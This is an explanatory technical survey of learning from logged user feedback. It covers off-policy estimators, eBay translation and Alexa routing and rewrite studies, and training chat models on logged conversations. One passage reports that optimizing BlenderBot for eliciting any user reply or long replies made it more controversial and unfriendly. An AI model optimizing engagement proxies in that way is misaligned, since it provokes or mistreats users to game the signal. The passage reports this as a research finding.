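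One remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit M with M. Clipping the weights in the example at 2 cuts the standard error for short answers from 3.5 points to 1.5. But it also lowers the estimate for short answers from 0.30 to 0.15 and the estimate for long answers from 0.40 to 0.34, which nearly doubles the gap between them.

A self-normalized estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of turns. In the example both are 1,000, but chance usually makes them differ. Suppose the assistant gave short answers to 110 coding requests and 390 chat requests. The weights for short answers would then add up to 1,037.5. If users copied every answer, the ordinary estimate of the copy rate would be 104%, while the self-normalized estimate would be 100%. Self-normalizing introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

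Doubly robust estimation starts from a model that predicts the reaction to each answer, then uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ],

where r̂ is the predicted reaction. Suppose the model predicts copy rates of 0.4 for short coding answers and 0.1 for short chat answers. On its own, it would estimate 0.25 for a policy that always answers briefly. But the log has 50 copies of short coding answers where the model expected 40. Those 10 extra copies, with a weight of 5, add 50/1,000 = 0.05 and bring the estimate to 0.30. The result is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are right. When the model is good, the errors are small, so large weights do less damage.

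A very good model may not need propensity weights. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained small language models to choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a banking query, using only a record of whether each logged choice was right. Training on 5,000 logged choices, including the wrong ones, raised accuracy by 2.6 points over the common practice of training only on the correct ones. When the task was to sort texts by emotion, where the model that made the logged choices was often wrong, the advantage was 21.7 points in a single run. Adding propensity weights gave no further improvement in the banking test.

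This makes sense because the chance that an option is right doesn't depend on how often the old policy chose it. In the copy-rate example, a model given the task as input would learn all four copy rates and get 0.30 and 0.40 without weighting, while a model given only the answer's length would get 0.18 and 0.52. Yuan's models took the whole request as input, and the feedback came from known correct labels, so this test had none of the hidden differences between users that make real logs hard to model.

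### Choosing a policy from noisy estimates

Developers usually want to find the best of many possible policies, which creates another problem. Policies that differ greatly from the old one have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to look good by luck. Counterfactual risk minimization, the method Swaminathan and Joachims introduced, subtracts a penalty for noise and picks the policy with the highest value of

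V̂(π) − λ√(Var/n),

where V̂ uses clipped weights, Var is the variance of the weighted reactions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one policy has an estimated copy rate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.02, and a more adventurous one has 0.45 with a standard error of 0.08. With λ = 1, they score 0.38 and 0.37, so the method chooses the first.

The penalty comes from a bound on the estimate's error. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) summarizes this bound as at most on the order of √(Var × C/n) + C/n, where C measures the complexity of the set of policies being considered. A more complex set therefore needs more data to get the same bound.

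Swaminathan and Joachims also found that the scoring scale matters. Suppose an uncopied answer has a loss of 1 and a copied one a loss of 0. A policy that never gives any logged answer then has weights of zero everywhere, so its estimated loss is zero, the best possible value. If a copy instead has a reward of 1 and anything else a reward of 0, as in the formulas above, the same policy has an estimated reward of zero, which is the worst possible value.

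They tested the method on four datasets in which each item has several correct labels, showing the learner only how many of the old policy's labels were wrong. On one dataset, the old policy made an average of 3.4 errors per item. Clipped weighting reduced this to 2.8 without the penalty and 2.2 with it. Training on the full correct labels reduced it to 1.2. On another dataset, the penalty made almost no difference (0.918 errors compared with 0.921).

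### Systems that do not explore

All these methods need an old policy that sometimes varied its answers to the same kind of request. If the assistant in the copy-rate example had given long answers to every coding request and short answers to every chat request, the log would contain no short coding answers to weight. The formula would then estimate a copy rate of 0.05 for a policy that always answers briefly, when the true rate is 0.30.

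Translation services often log the output of deterministic systems, which never explore alternative translations. Lawrence (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, considers off-policy methods "theoretically questionable" for such logs. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, applied them anyway, treating every propensity as 1. A system trained to maximize Σᵢ rᵢπ(aᵢ|xᵢ) can raise its score by making every logged translation more likely, including poor ones that earned only a little reward. Self-normalizing prevents this, because raising all the probabilities by the same factor then leaves the score unchanged. In simulations, their methods improved translations by up to 2 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. They suggest that the variety of sentences partly replaces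 exploration, though this requires the system to generalize correctly from one sentence to another.

The first test with real users was less encouraging. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used eBay logs of 148,000 ratings, from one to five stars, that shoppers gave to eBay's Spanish translations of 69,412 English product titles. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations, their ratings were unrelated to the shoppers' (a rank correlation of −0.05), but the experts also barely agreed with one another.

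| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No training on product titles | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| The same with randomly reassigned ratings | 28.19 |
| Imitating five-star translations | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.47 |

Training on the star ratings was no better than training on noise. Imitating the five-star translations improved the system, but imitating all the translations improved it just as much. The improvement therefore came from training on product titles rather than from shoppers' ratings.

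Kreutzer and colleagues got better results from search queries than from star ratings. A shopper who wanted a bicycle lock might search for "candado", and eBay would translate the query into English, find products, and translate their titles back into Spanish, perhaps using "cerradura" instead. The researchers trained the system on 164,065 titles that shoppers had clicked, rewarding translations that used the shoppers' search words. This gave a BLEU score of 34.52, compared with 34.39 for imitating all the clicked titles without the reward. The score for matching search words rose more, from 63.2 to 68.1, but it measured nearly the same thing as the reward. Implicit feedback helped, but it accounted for little of the 6-point gain in BLEU over the original system. Search queries probably worked better than star ratings because they contain some of the words the user wanted, as follow-up corrections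 do.

Chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so their logs contain some exploration, but public datasets often lack the propensities, which are the probabilities with which the model chose its words. WildChat, which contains conversations with OpenAI's models, doesn't include them, so Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) had to use a biased approximation when they trained on it in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*.

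### Weights for whole texts

Saving the propensities would not be enough for long answers. A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes each token 5% less likely, the weight is about 1/28,500. A few logged answers would then determine the whole estimate, even though the two models' token probabilities differ by only 5%.

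The copy-rate example avoided this by treating all short answers as one choice. Recent methods also group texts. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a system that picks one of 1,000 words to add to a prompt so that a language model writes a film description suited to the reader. Their method weights each logged description by how likely each policy was to produce something similar, whichever word it picked. A broad definition of "similar" keeps the weights small but introduces bias if readers react differently to descriptions that are grouped together. With 50,000 logged descriptions, the method improved on descriptions written without an added word by about five times as much, on average, as the other methods did.

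*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a program to sort texts into a few types. Training favors types that predict the reaction and that the old system used across many kinds of request. The developer then estimates which type works best for each request. To produce an answer, the old system writes drafts until one is of the chosen type. If it writes that type 20% of the time, this takes five drafts on average.

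The method reuses the old system's drafts because the copy rates in the example, 0.30 for short answers and 0.40 for long ones, apply only to answers as that system wrote them. A new model that wrote clumsier short answers could do worse than 0.30, and the log wouldn't show it. The drawback of reusing old drafts is that the method can't learn to prefer the better of two answers of the same type.

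On a test with film descriptions, this approach raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. Predicting the reaction to each type gave a gain of 0.133, compared with 0.103 for inverse propensity scoring and 0.109 for doubly robust estimation. On news headlines the order was reversed, though the differences were within the margin of error. Because a program supplied the readers' reactions in both studies, the results show that grouping makes the statistics workable, but not that real readers would prefer the new texts.

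### Routing requests in Alexa

Amazon has tested off-policy learning on a much larger scale, for a task with few options. Alexa's routing system decides which "skill" (a program for music, shopping and so on) should handle each request. In *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (2022), Kachuee, Nam and colleagues trained a routing policy with inverse propensity scoring, using a satisfaction score as the reward. The new policy learned, for example, to send "get some cheeto puffs" to shopping instead of to a question-answering skill.

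To avoid sudden changes, they combined the new policy with a copy of the existing one. If the new policy agrees with the old one κ of the time on some kind of request, and the target for agreement is κ\*, the copy handles a share of

(κ\* − κ)/(1 − κ)

of those requests. With 80% agreement and a target of 90%, the copy would handle half.

The team tested four weekly versions on live traffic with about 6 million customers, and the average reward tended to rise over the four versions. Before each release, they had estimated the reward from logs. These estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the live results, although the absolute levels differed. The estimate for the fourth version was slightly lower than for the third (93.75% versus 93.88%), and the live reward also dropped.

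This is good evidence that off-policy estimates can rank real policies under favorable conditions. Alexa chose among a limited number of candidates, and each of the four versions made the same choice as the existing system about 98% of the time. The reward also came partly from models that predict satisfaction, so the test shows only that the logs predicted this score, which may differ from how customers felt.

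The acceptable amount of change depends on the task. In a follow-up, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (2022), Kachuee and Lee built such limits into the training. One of their settings required at least 99% agreement with the old policy for shopping and home automation, but only 90% for music and 80% for general knowledge.

### Users who do not react

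Weighting corrects for which answers users saw, but not for which users reacted, and that can depend on whether the answer satisfied them. Suppose an answer satisfies 800 of 1,000 users, and 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones press a thumbs button. The log then contains 40 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, so the answer appears to satisfy only half its users.

In general, if s is the share of users who are satisfied, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that satisfied and dissatisfied users react, the share of positive reactions is

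sp₁/(sp₁ + (1 − s)p₀).

In inverse propensity scoring, a reaction's weight depends only on how likely the assistant was to give that answer to that kind of request, so all reactions to the same answer and kind of request get the same weight. With a weight of 5, the 40 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down become 200 of each, and the share of thumbs-up is still half. Showing answers at random, as in a live experiment, doesn't change that share either.

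Dividing each count by the probability of reacting would recover the number of users in each group, since 40/0.05 = 800 and 40/0.20 = 200. But the log doesn't contain those probabilities, and it would show the same 40 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down if 500 of the 1,000 users were satisfied and everyone had an 8% chance of reacting.

The error can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a longer answer satisfies only 600 of 1,000 users, but only 5% of the dissatisfied users rate it because most give up silently. It would get 30 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, or 60% positive, and look better than the answer that satisfied 800.

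The 0.30 and 0.40 likewise estimate how often users would copy the answer, not how often they would like it, much as click rates depend partly on whether searchers looked at the result.

Some researchers separately model the chance that a user reacts. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studied an AI health coach that could search the web, run code and send email. Seven students used it and rated 280 of 350 turns. Ozolcer and Bae hadn't recorded propensities, so they trained models to estimate how likely the coach was to use a tool or give a detailed answer. The estimates for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size could turn a propensity of 0.20 into 0.36, which would reduce the weight, its inverse, from 5 to 2.8.

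They then estimated the probability p̂ that a user would rate each turn, and used it in a doubly robust formula, where the correction for each rated turn is

(w/p̂) × (r − r̂).

This gives more weight to ratings from turns that users rarely rate. It works if the log records whatever affects the decision to rate, such as the length of the conversation. If two turns look identical in the log, but one user was content and rated the answer while the other was annoyed and didn't, the model wrongly assigns both turns the same probability of being rated.

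Always using a tool scored highest on the researchers' combined measure, at 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one, but the margins of error overlapped. Estimated satisfaction was nearly the same under both policies overall, but it was much lower with tools for users who knew little about health information and were confident in their abilities. That result may reflect only one or two people, because there were only seven students across four groups.

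To estimate p₁ and p₀, a developer would need to know how some of the silent users felt. One way is to pay a random sample of all users to give a rating, then check which of them had also reacted without being asked. Some would still refuse, but far fewer than the number who ignore the thumbs buttons.

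## Voice assistants that learn from rephrased requests

Several years before ChatGPT, Amazon was using implicit signals to correct errors in its voice assistant, Alexa. When a request failed, customers might interrupt Alexa and rephrase it, according to Scientific American's *How Alexa Learns*. If they let the second answer finish, the first request probably should have had the same answer. Amazon used these rephrased requests to create automatic corrections, which by early 2020 were fixing millions of requests a week, according to Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects*.

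Alexa transcribes speech into text and then interprets the text as a domain (such as music), an intent (such as playing music) and details such as an album's name. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2020) show in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* that requests can go wrong at each stage. Alexa transcribed "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons". It misinterpreted "don't play this song again skip", although "thumbs down this song" would have worked. Users also make mistakes, such as asking for "bazzi angel" when they want "Beautiful" by Bazzi. Replacing the text before Alexa interprets it can fix all three kinds of error.

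### Detecting a rephrase

A program finds repairs in a log by checking whether requests that one user made close together express the same intent. The simplest test is edit distance, the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one request into the other. Ignoring spaces, turning "play maj and dragons" into "play imagine dragons" takes four changes, and turning "turn on Wi-Fi" into "turn off Wi-Fi" takes two. About a fifth of the letters differ in both cases, even though turning the Wi-Fi off is a new command rather than a repair.

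Pairs of similar requests are common. For *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) sampled 1,000 pairs of similar but not identical requests made to a Yahoo Japan assistant within 30 minutes of each other. A developer listened to the recordings and looked for the cause of each second request. In 38.7% of pairs, nothing had gone wrong with the first request. Speech recognition had failed in 31.7% and interpretation in 17.3%.

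Requests for unsupported actions caused only 1.4% of the errors in the sample, compared with 14% of all errors in another assistant. Sano and colleagues conclude that people who learn that an assistant can't do something tend to give up instead of rephrasing. A system that learns only from rephrases would therefore miss most of these failures.

Comparing sounds as well as letters helps link a mistranscribed name such as "lenas x" with "lil nas x". Neither comparison would link "don't ever play that song again" with "thumbs down this song". Developers link requests like these by training a neural network to convert each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers.

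Context helps to distinguish corrections from new requests. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems* that models did significantly better when they also used the surrounding conversation, the user's reactions and the time between turns than when they compared only the two requests. Someone who interrupts a weather report to speak again is more likely to be correcting Alexa than someone who listens to the end and asks about tomorrow.

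### Choosing a rewrite with a Markov chain

A repair found in one conversation may not suit other users, so Ponnusamy and colleagues combined three months of logs from millions of customers in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current state. They split the logs into sessions wherever more than 45 seconds passed between requests. Each state is an interpretation of a request, so "play Despicable Me" and "put on Despicable Me" count as the same state.

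Every session ends in success or failure, which are "absorbing" states because nothing follows them. A session fails if the user ends it by interrupting, for example with "stop", or if they leave after Alexa reports that it could not handle the request. All other sessions count as successes.

The probability of moving from state i to state j is the number of times j directly followed i, divided by the number of times i occurred. These probabilities form the transition matrix

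A = [ Q R ; 0 I ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Q contains the probabilities of moving from one request to another, and R the probabilities of ending in success or failure. The lower row keeps finished sessions where they are. Multiplying Q by itself n times gives the probabilities of getting from one request to another in exactly n steps, and adding up all the powers gives

N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹.

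The entry N(s, t) is the average number of times that a session starting with request s reaches request t. The score for rewriting s as t is

N(s, t) × Pr(success directly after t).

This equals the share of sessions starting with s that end successfully at t. The system picks the t with the highest score and leaves the request unchanged if that t is s itself.

Here is an invented case with two requests:

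| Request | Ends in success | Ends in failure | Leads to "play imagine dragons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "play maj and dragons" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "play imagine dragons" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The rewrite scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, compared with 0.10 for leaving the request alone, so the system makes the rewrite. If 20% of users repeated the failed request and only 30% gave up, the average session would include "play maj and dragons" 1/(1 − 0.20) = 1.25 times, which would raise the two scores to 0.45 and 0.125.

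If everyone who said "play maj and dragons" wanted the band, the rewrite would work about 90% of the time. Its score is only 0.36 because just 40% of users made the repair themselves. If only 10% had, the score would be 0.09 and the system would leave the request unchanged, even though the repair worked just as well for those who tried it.

With about a million states, the full matrix was too large to invert. But 97.3% of states typically reached an ending within five steps, so the team solved a small matrix for each state. Amazon stored the resulting rewrites in a lookup table that it updated daily. Alexa applied them without asking for confirmation, because the team thought asking would annoy users.

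### How well the rewrites worked

Annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and judged 93.4% accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrases scored 55.2% on the same requests. One weakness was that it could not detect requests that already worked.

In a live test of more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of defects (unsatisfactory responses) by more than 30%. Three months after launch, rewrites that had significantly lowered the defect rate outnumbered those that had significantly raised it by 11.8 to 1. This ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, however many people used it.

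A model counted the defects from the user's words and Alexa's response, so it could count a request as a success if the user accepted the wrong song without complaining. The annotators' ratio was almost the same, at 12.0, so the improvement probably did not come only from errors in the model.

Some rewrites were clearly bad. "Play swaggy playlist" became "shuffle my songs", apparently because users had tried many different requests before settling for something general. "Play carter five by lil wayne" became "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the newer album had been unavailable for a time, so users had asked for something similar.

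In an expanded version of the paper, Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2021) describe a safeguard that compares the defect rates of original and rewritten requests every four hours and removes rewrites that do worse. But they estimated that about 6.4% of distinct rewrites were bad and that the safeguard caught only 12.9% of those. It would catch a larger share if rewrites were weighted by use, because common rewrites produce more evidence.

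Rare requests are hard to check this way. In one of the paper's examples, "play walk hard by dewey cox" failed six out of eight times, and the rewrite "play walk hard" failed eight out of 24 times. The paper calls this improvement significant at the 0.01 level, but the p-value is about 0.02. The rewrite probably helped, but 32 requests were too few to meet the 0.01 standard.

### Correcting the interpretation instead of the words

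A lookup table can correct only requests it contains. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, used repairs to improve Alexa's language understanding itself, so that corrections could extend to new wordings. Their method has two models:

- **The defect identification model** predicts from a request and its context whether the user will be dissatisfied. Failures that it can predict with confidence are probably systematic, so developers can do something about them.
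- **The defect correction model** chooses a better interpretation from the alternatives Alexa had already considered. It learned from over 8 million pairs of a failed request and a successful rephrase, on the assumption that the rephrase's interpretation was also right for the original.

The identification model filtered more than a million apparent defects down to about 300,000. Language understanding errors caused 39.0% of the remaining defects, up from 14.3% before filtering. The correction model then relabeled these requests, and the team used them to train a final step that reorders Alexa's possible interpretations.

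The updated system interpreted more than 99% of requests the same way as the old one. Annotators compared 2,000 cases where the two differed, 200 from each of ten domains. They preferred the new interpretation in 367 cases and the old one in 196, judged 1,412 equal, and could not decide on 25. Most of the gain came from a few domains. For factual questions, annotators preferred the new interpretation in 77 cases and the old one in 25, while for one type of media request the counts were 13 and 12.

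The method also did better when measured by users' reactions than by annotators' judgments. In a live test of about 20 intents, the dissatisfaction detector flagged 42.2% of the changed requests, down from 72.9%. Annotators had rated 71% of changes neither better nor worse, but they judged different requests, so the two results may not conflict. The detector's errors could also have favored the new system, which was trained partly on the detector's labels.

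### Learning from logs that the rewrites have changed

Once rewrites are live, they affect the logs the system learns from. In the invented example, users who say "play maj and dragons" now hear Imagine Dragons, and 90% of their sessions succeed. If the system logs these successes under the original words, those words seem to need no correction, so it drops the rewrite. Success falls back to 10%, users start rephrasing again, and the system relearns the rewrite. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes this oscillation and proposes a fix.

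Recording every rewrite as if the user had said it causes a different problem. If "play la da dee" works but Alexa starts rewriting it as "play lady", every failure of the rewrite makes the original request look worse than it is. The methods for biased logs discussed earlier would have similar trouble with either kind of record, because they need to know which action the system took.

The 2022 system decides how much to believe each rewrite. Let α be the probability that a request succeeds more often with the rewrite than without it, and let ρ measure, from 0 to 1, how closely the rewrite resembles the user's next request in spelling and sound. The model gives the link from the original to the rewrite a weight of α, and the link from the rewrite to the next request a weight of β = α^ρ. It also adds a direct link from the original to the next request, skipping the rewrite, with a weight of

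γ = 1 − αβ.

If the user's next request closely resembles the rewrite (ρ = 1), the rewrite probably missed what they wanted. When the rewrite usually works (α = 0.9), the direct link still gets a weight of only 0.19. When it often fails (α = 0.3), the weight rises to 0.91, so the model mostly ignores the rewrite. The system estimates α from the user's own history if there is enough data. Otherwise it uses data from all users or, if that is also insufficient, from similar kinds of rewrites.

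In tests that ran for nearly six weeks in six languages, this version had between 22.7% (German) and 31.2% (French) fewer defects than the earlier system. It also got better at choosing good rewrites as it learned from new logs, while the older model got worse. However, α depends on another model's estimates of how well each interaction went. If that model regularly misclassifies silence as satisfaction, bad rewrites will get high values of α.

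### Silence, refinements and changes of mind

Treating silence as success is safer for some requests than for others. If Alexa turns on the wrong lamp, the user will probably correct it at once, but someone cooking dinner may let the wrong song play. If the rewrite plays the right music for 80% of users and half of the others don't complain, the measured success rate is 90%. The 45-second limit adds to the error, because a user who listens for a minute before asking again starts a new session, and the earlier session counts as a success.

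As in chat, a second request may also refine one that already worked. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Panyam Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which a user asks the price of milk, gets an answer, and then asks the price of organic milk. Alexa's defect model gave the first answer a 90% chance of being defective, although nothing was wrong with it.

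The Markov chain avoids this error as long as most users stop after the first answer. If 60% stop and 40% ask about organic milk, and 90% of those follow-ups succeed, rewriting the request scores 0.36, against 0.60 for leaving it unchanged. But if 70% ask about organic milk, rewriting scores 0.63 against 0.30, and the system would change a question about milk into one about organic milk even though every first answer was correct. A success rate based on the last request is therefore misleading for tasks that people normally carry out in several steps.

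Komma and colleagues had experts judge whole conversations instead. A model trained on their judgments reached an F1 score of 0.81 at finding defective conversations, compared with 0.75 for a method that used only the last turn's defect score. On shopping questions, a task not included in the model's training, the scores were 0.60 and 0.31. The new model was still poor at separating refinements from rephrases, partly because it used the old model's output.

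Changes of mind are the hardest case. A user who gives up on one album and plays another leaves the same record as a user who successfully rephrased a request. Combining data from many users filters out isolated changes of mind, but not common ones. If an album is unavailable and 30% of users ask for the same alternative, which plays successfully 90% of the time, that rewrite scores 0.27. The original request may have a success rate close to zero, so the system would favor the wrong rewrite, and more data would only reinforce the error.

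### Personalized rewrites

Pooling works best for requests that mean the same thing to nearly everyone. Ponnusamy and colleagues list the change from "play rumer" to "play rumor by lee brice" as a good rewrite, but Rumer is also a British singer, and her fans would get the wrong music. The 2021 paper acknowledges that a rewrite can help most users while hurting those with other preferences. Park and colleagues found a similar bias toward the majority. A user trying out a particular type of media asked for "Wings of Fire", but the updated model chose a more popular type with content of the same name.

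The right correction to a smart-home request may depend entirely on the household. In *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (2020), Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan and colleagues gave a model each user's successful smart-home requests from the previous four weeks. If Alexa transcribed "launch room on" and the user had never mentioned a launch room but often used "laundry room", the model could correct the name. It could also combine "turn off" from the new request with "bedroom" from the user's history.

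The researchers tested whether the model could predict how users would rephrase failed requests. Average precision over all levels of recall was 0.856 with the user's history and 0.225 without it. With the history, the model could find 42% of the correct rewrites at 90% precision, a level of precision it never reached without the history. The test users were not in the training data, so the model had learned from other people how to use a history and took the names from each user's own record.

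This is strong evidence that a few weeks of one person's behavior can resolve ambiguities that pooled data can't. But the task was unusually favorable, because people use the same few devices repeatedly and easily notice a wrong action. The history consisted of requests after which the user made no further change for a set period, so the lack of a correction counted as success here too. A user's history also doesn't help with a newly installed lamp. Amazon Science's *New Alexa features* describes how Amazon later let customers directly teach Alexa the meaning of requests it could not interpret.

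### Voice assistants with large language models

Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa+, relies on large language models. Amazon says Alexa+ chooses the model best suited to each request from a set that includes Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether Alexa+ still learns to rewrite requests from the way users rephrase failed ones.

Reviews suggest the signals have changed. A Consumer Reports reviewer found that Alexa+ understood a five-year-old's pauses and repeated words, which had regularly confused the old version. With fewer misunderstandings, users should make fewer repairs. A reviewer quoted by Tom's Guide had longer conversations with more back-and-forth, so a larger share of follow-ups may now be refinements. Longer and more varied requests would also match entries in a lookup table less often.

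9to5Mac reports that in testing, Alexa+ also ignored requests to cancel alarms, which the old Alexa handled more reliably. A user might not discover the error until the alarm rang the next morning, and by then the session would already have counted as a success under the 45-second rule.

Research on conversational search still uses query rewriting, but often without drawing on users' rephrased requests. *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025* describes a system in which a language model rewrites each request using the conversation and a store of facts about the user. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026), a model rewrites a query, checks the retrieved passages, and decides whether to try again. Such a system can correct a query before the user sees a bad answer, in which case the log contains no rephrased request to learn from.

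## Training language models on logged conversations

Rewriting a request helps only if the assistant can already answer the new version well. To improve the answers themselves, a developer can train a model on how users reacted to past ones. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* was an early attempt, using 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot, sent from August 2022 to January 2023. For each of several user reactions, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a message would get that reaction. BlenderBot then generated 20 possible replies, and the classifier selected the one it scored highest.

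Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original BlenderBot's. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| Reaction the classifier predicted | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
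| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Optimizing BlenderBot for long user replies improved its ratings most but made it unfriendly more often. Optimizing for any reply at all made it more controversial without improving its ratings, perhaps because people answer when provoked. Using signals based on positive sentiment or joy reduced both problems.

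The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each row is based on 200 messages. If so, the rise in controversial messages from 17% to 24.5% is about 1.9 times its standard error, and the fall from 17% to 8.5% is about 2.6 times. The evidence that optimizing for joy reduced BlenderBot's controversial messages is therefore stronger than the evidence that optimizing for replies increased them.

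### Four uses of one complaint

Later studies make more use of what the user wrote. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." A developer could use this objection in four ways.

| Method | Lesson for the model |
|---|---|
| Label | "YES, water is wet." was a bad answer |
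| Preference pair | "YES" is better than "YES, water is wet." |
| Rewrite | "YES" is the answer to imitate |
| Self-distillation | "YES" was right, but the words after it were not |

### Good and bad labels

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took three language models with no previous chat training and trained them to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised. An annotator compared 100 pairs of answers for each model and preferred the trained version 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the time.

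Most of this improvement probably came from learning to answer like a chatbot. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model won 78% of comparisons with its untrained version, and it still won 75% when trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers instead. The researchers then added answers that users had called wrong. They used KTO, a training method that accepts good and bad examples without pairing them, and the win rate rose from 78% to 79%.

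Liu and colleagues also tried KTO with labels from WildChat. It raised the score of Mistral-7B, the largest model in the earlier study, from 3.09 to 5.08 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions. The MT-Bench score of Vicuna-7B, which was already a chatbot, barely changed (6.09 to 6.15), and its score on WildBench, a set of longer and more complex requests, fell from 26.0 to 24.3.

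Labels worked much better in a game that Chen, Gul and colleagues designed for *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024). A person described several abstract shapes, and a model had to select them from ten pictures within 20 turns. After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the model read the players' messages and labeled each past move good or bad. The researchers then retrained the model on the moves labeled good and had people play with it again.

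Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. The researchers also tested the first model again in the last round, and it won only 33% of its games, so the players had not simply become better at describing shapes. Versions that also learned from bad moves did worse, and one that used KTO began to issue invalid commands. Ten pictures allow 1,024 possible selections, so ruling out one barely narrows down the right one. A chatbot has far more possible answers, which may be why KTO added so little in the other studies.

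The game also produces unusually clear feedback because the player has a definite target, can see each mistake immediately, and has to keep talking to win. In ordinary chat, reactions are vaguer and praise is rare, so *WildReward* searches for implicit approval as well, and trains a reward model to predict ordered levels of satisfaction instead of only good or bad.

### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry rule, but defines an answer's score as

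r = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β sets how much a change in probability counts. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the gap in scores is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. The predicted chance that the user prefers the first answer is then 53%. Training keeps widening the gap, with the largest updates for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

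The log contains the answer the user disliked but usually lacks a better answer to the same message. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to find dissatisfied users in WildChat and summarize what each one wanted. GPT-4 then wrote a new answer with that summary in its instructions. The new answer became the preferred response and the original became the rejected one, which gave 20,281 pairs. In another version, the small model being trained wrote both answers and was given the summary only for the preferred one.

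The researchers trained three small models on each version. As a control, they used prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset, and GPT-4 chose the better answer without any user feedback. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers on 805 questions. The scores below are win rates adjusted for length, because GPT-4 tends to favor long answers.

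| Model | Before training | GPT-4's answers: user feedback / control | Model's own answers: user feedback / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% / 32.5% | 29.0% / 27.2% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% / 32.2% | 30.1% / 28.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% / 40.6% | 42.6% / 38.3% |

Training with user feedback raised the win rate by an average of 9.7 points, but the control raised it by 8.0, so user feedback accounts for at most 1.8 points of the gain. This difference might come from WildChat's prompts, which were longer and came from real conversations, rather than from what users said about the answers.

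*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used real answers that users disliked as the rejected examples and had the model in training, rather than a stronger model, write the preferred ones. The model's prompt included the user's complaint. After each round of training, the improved model wrote new preferred answers. Starting from disliked answers suits the data, because about 12% of conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction.

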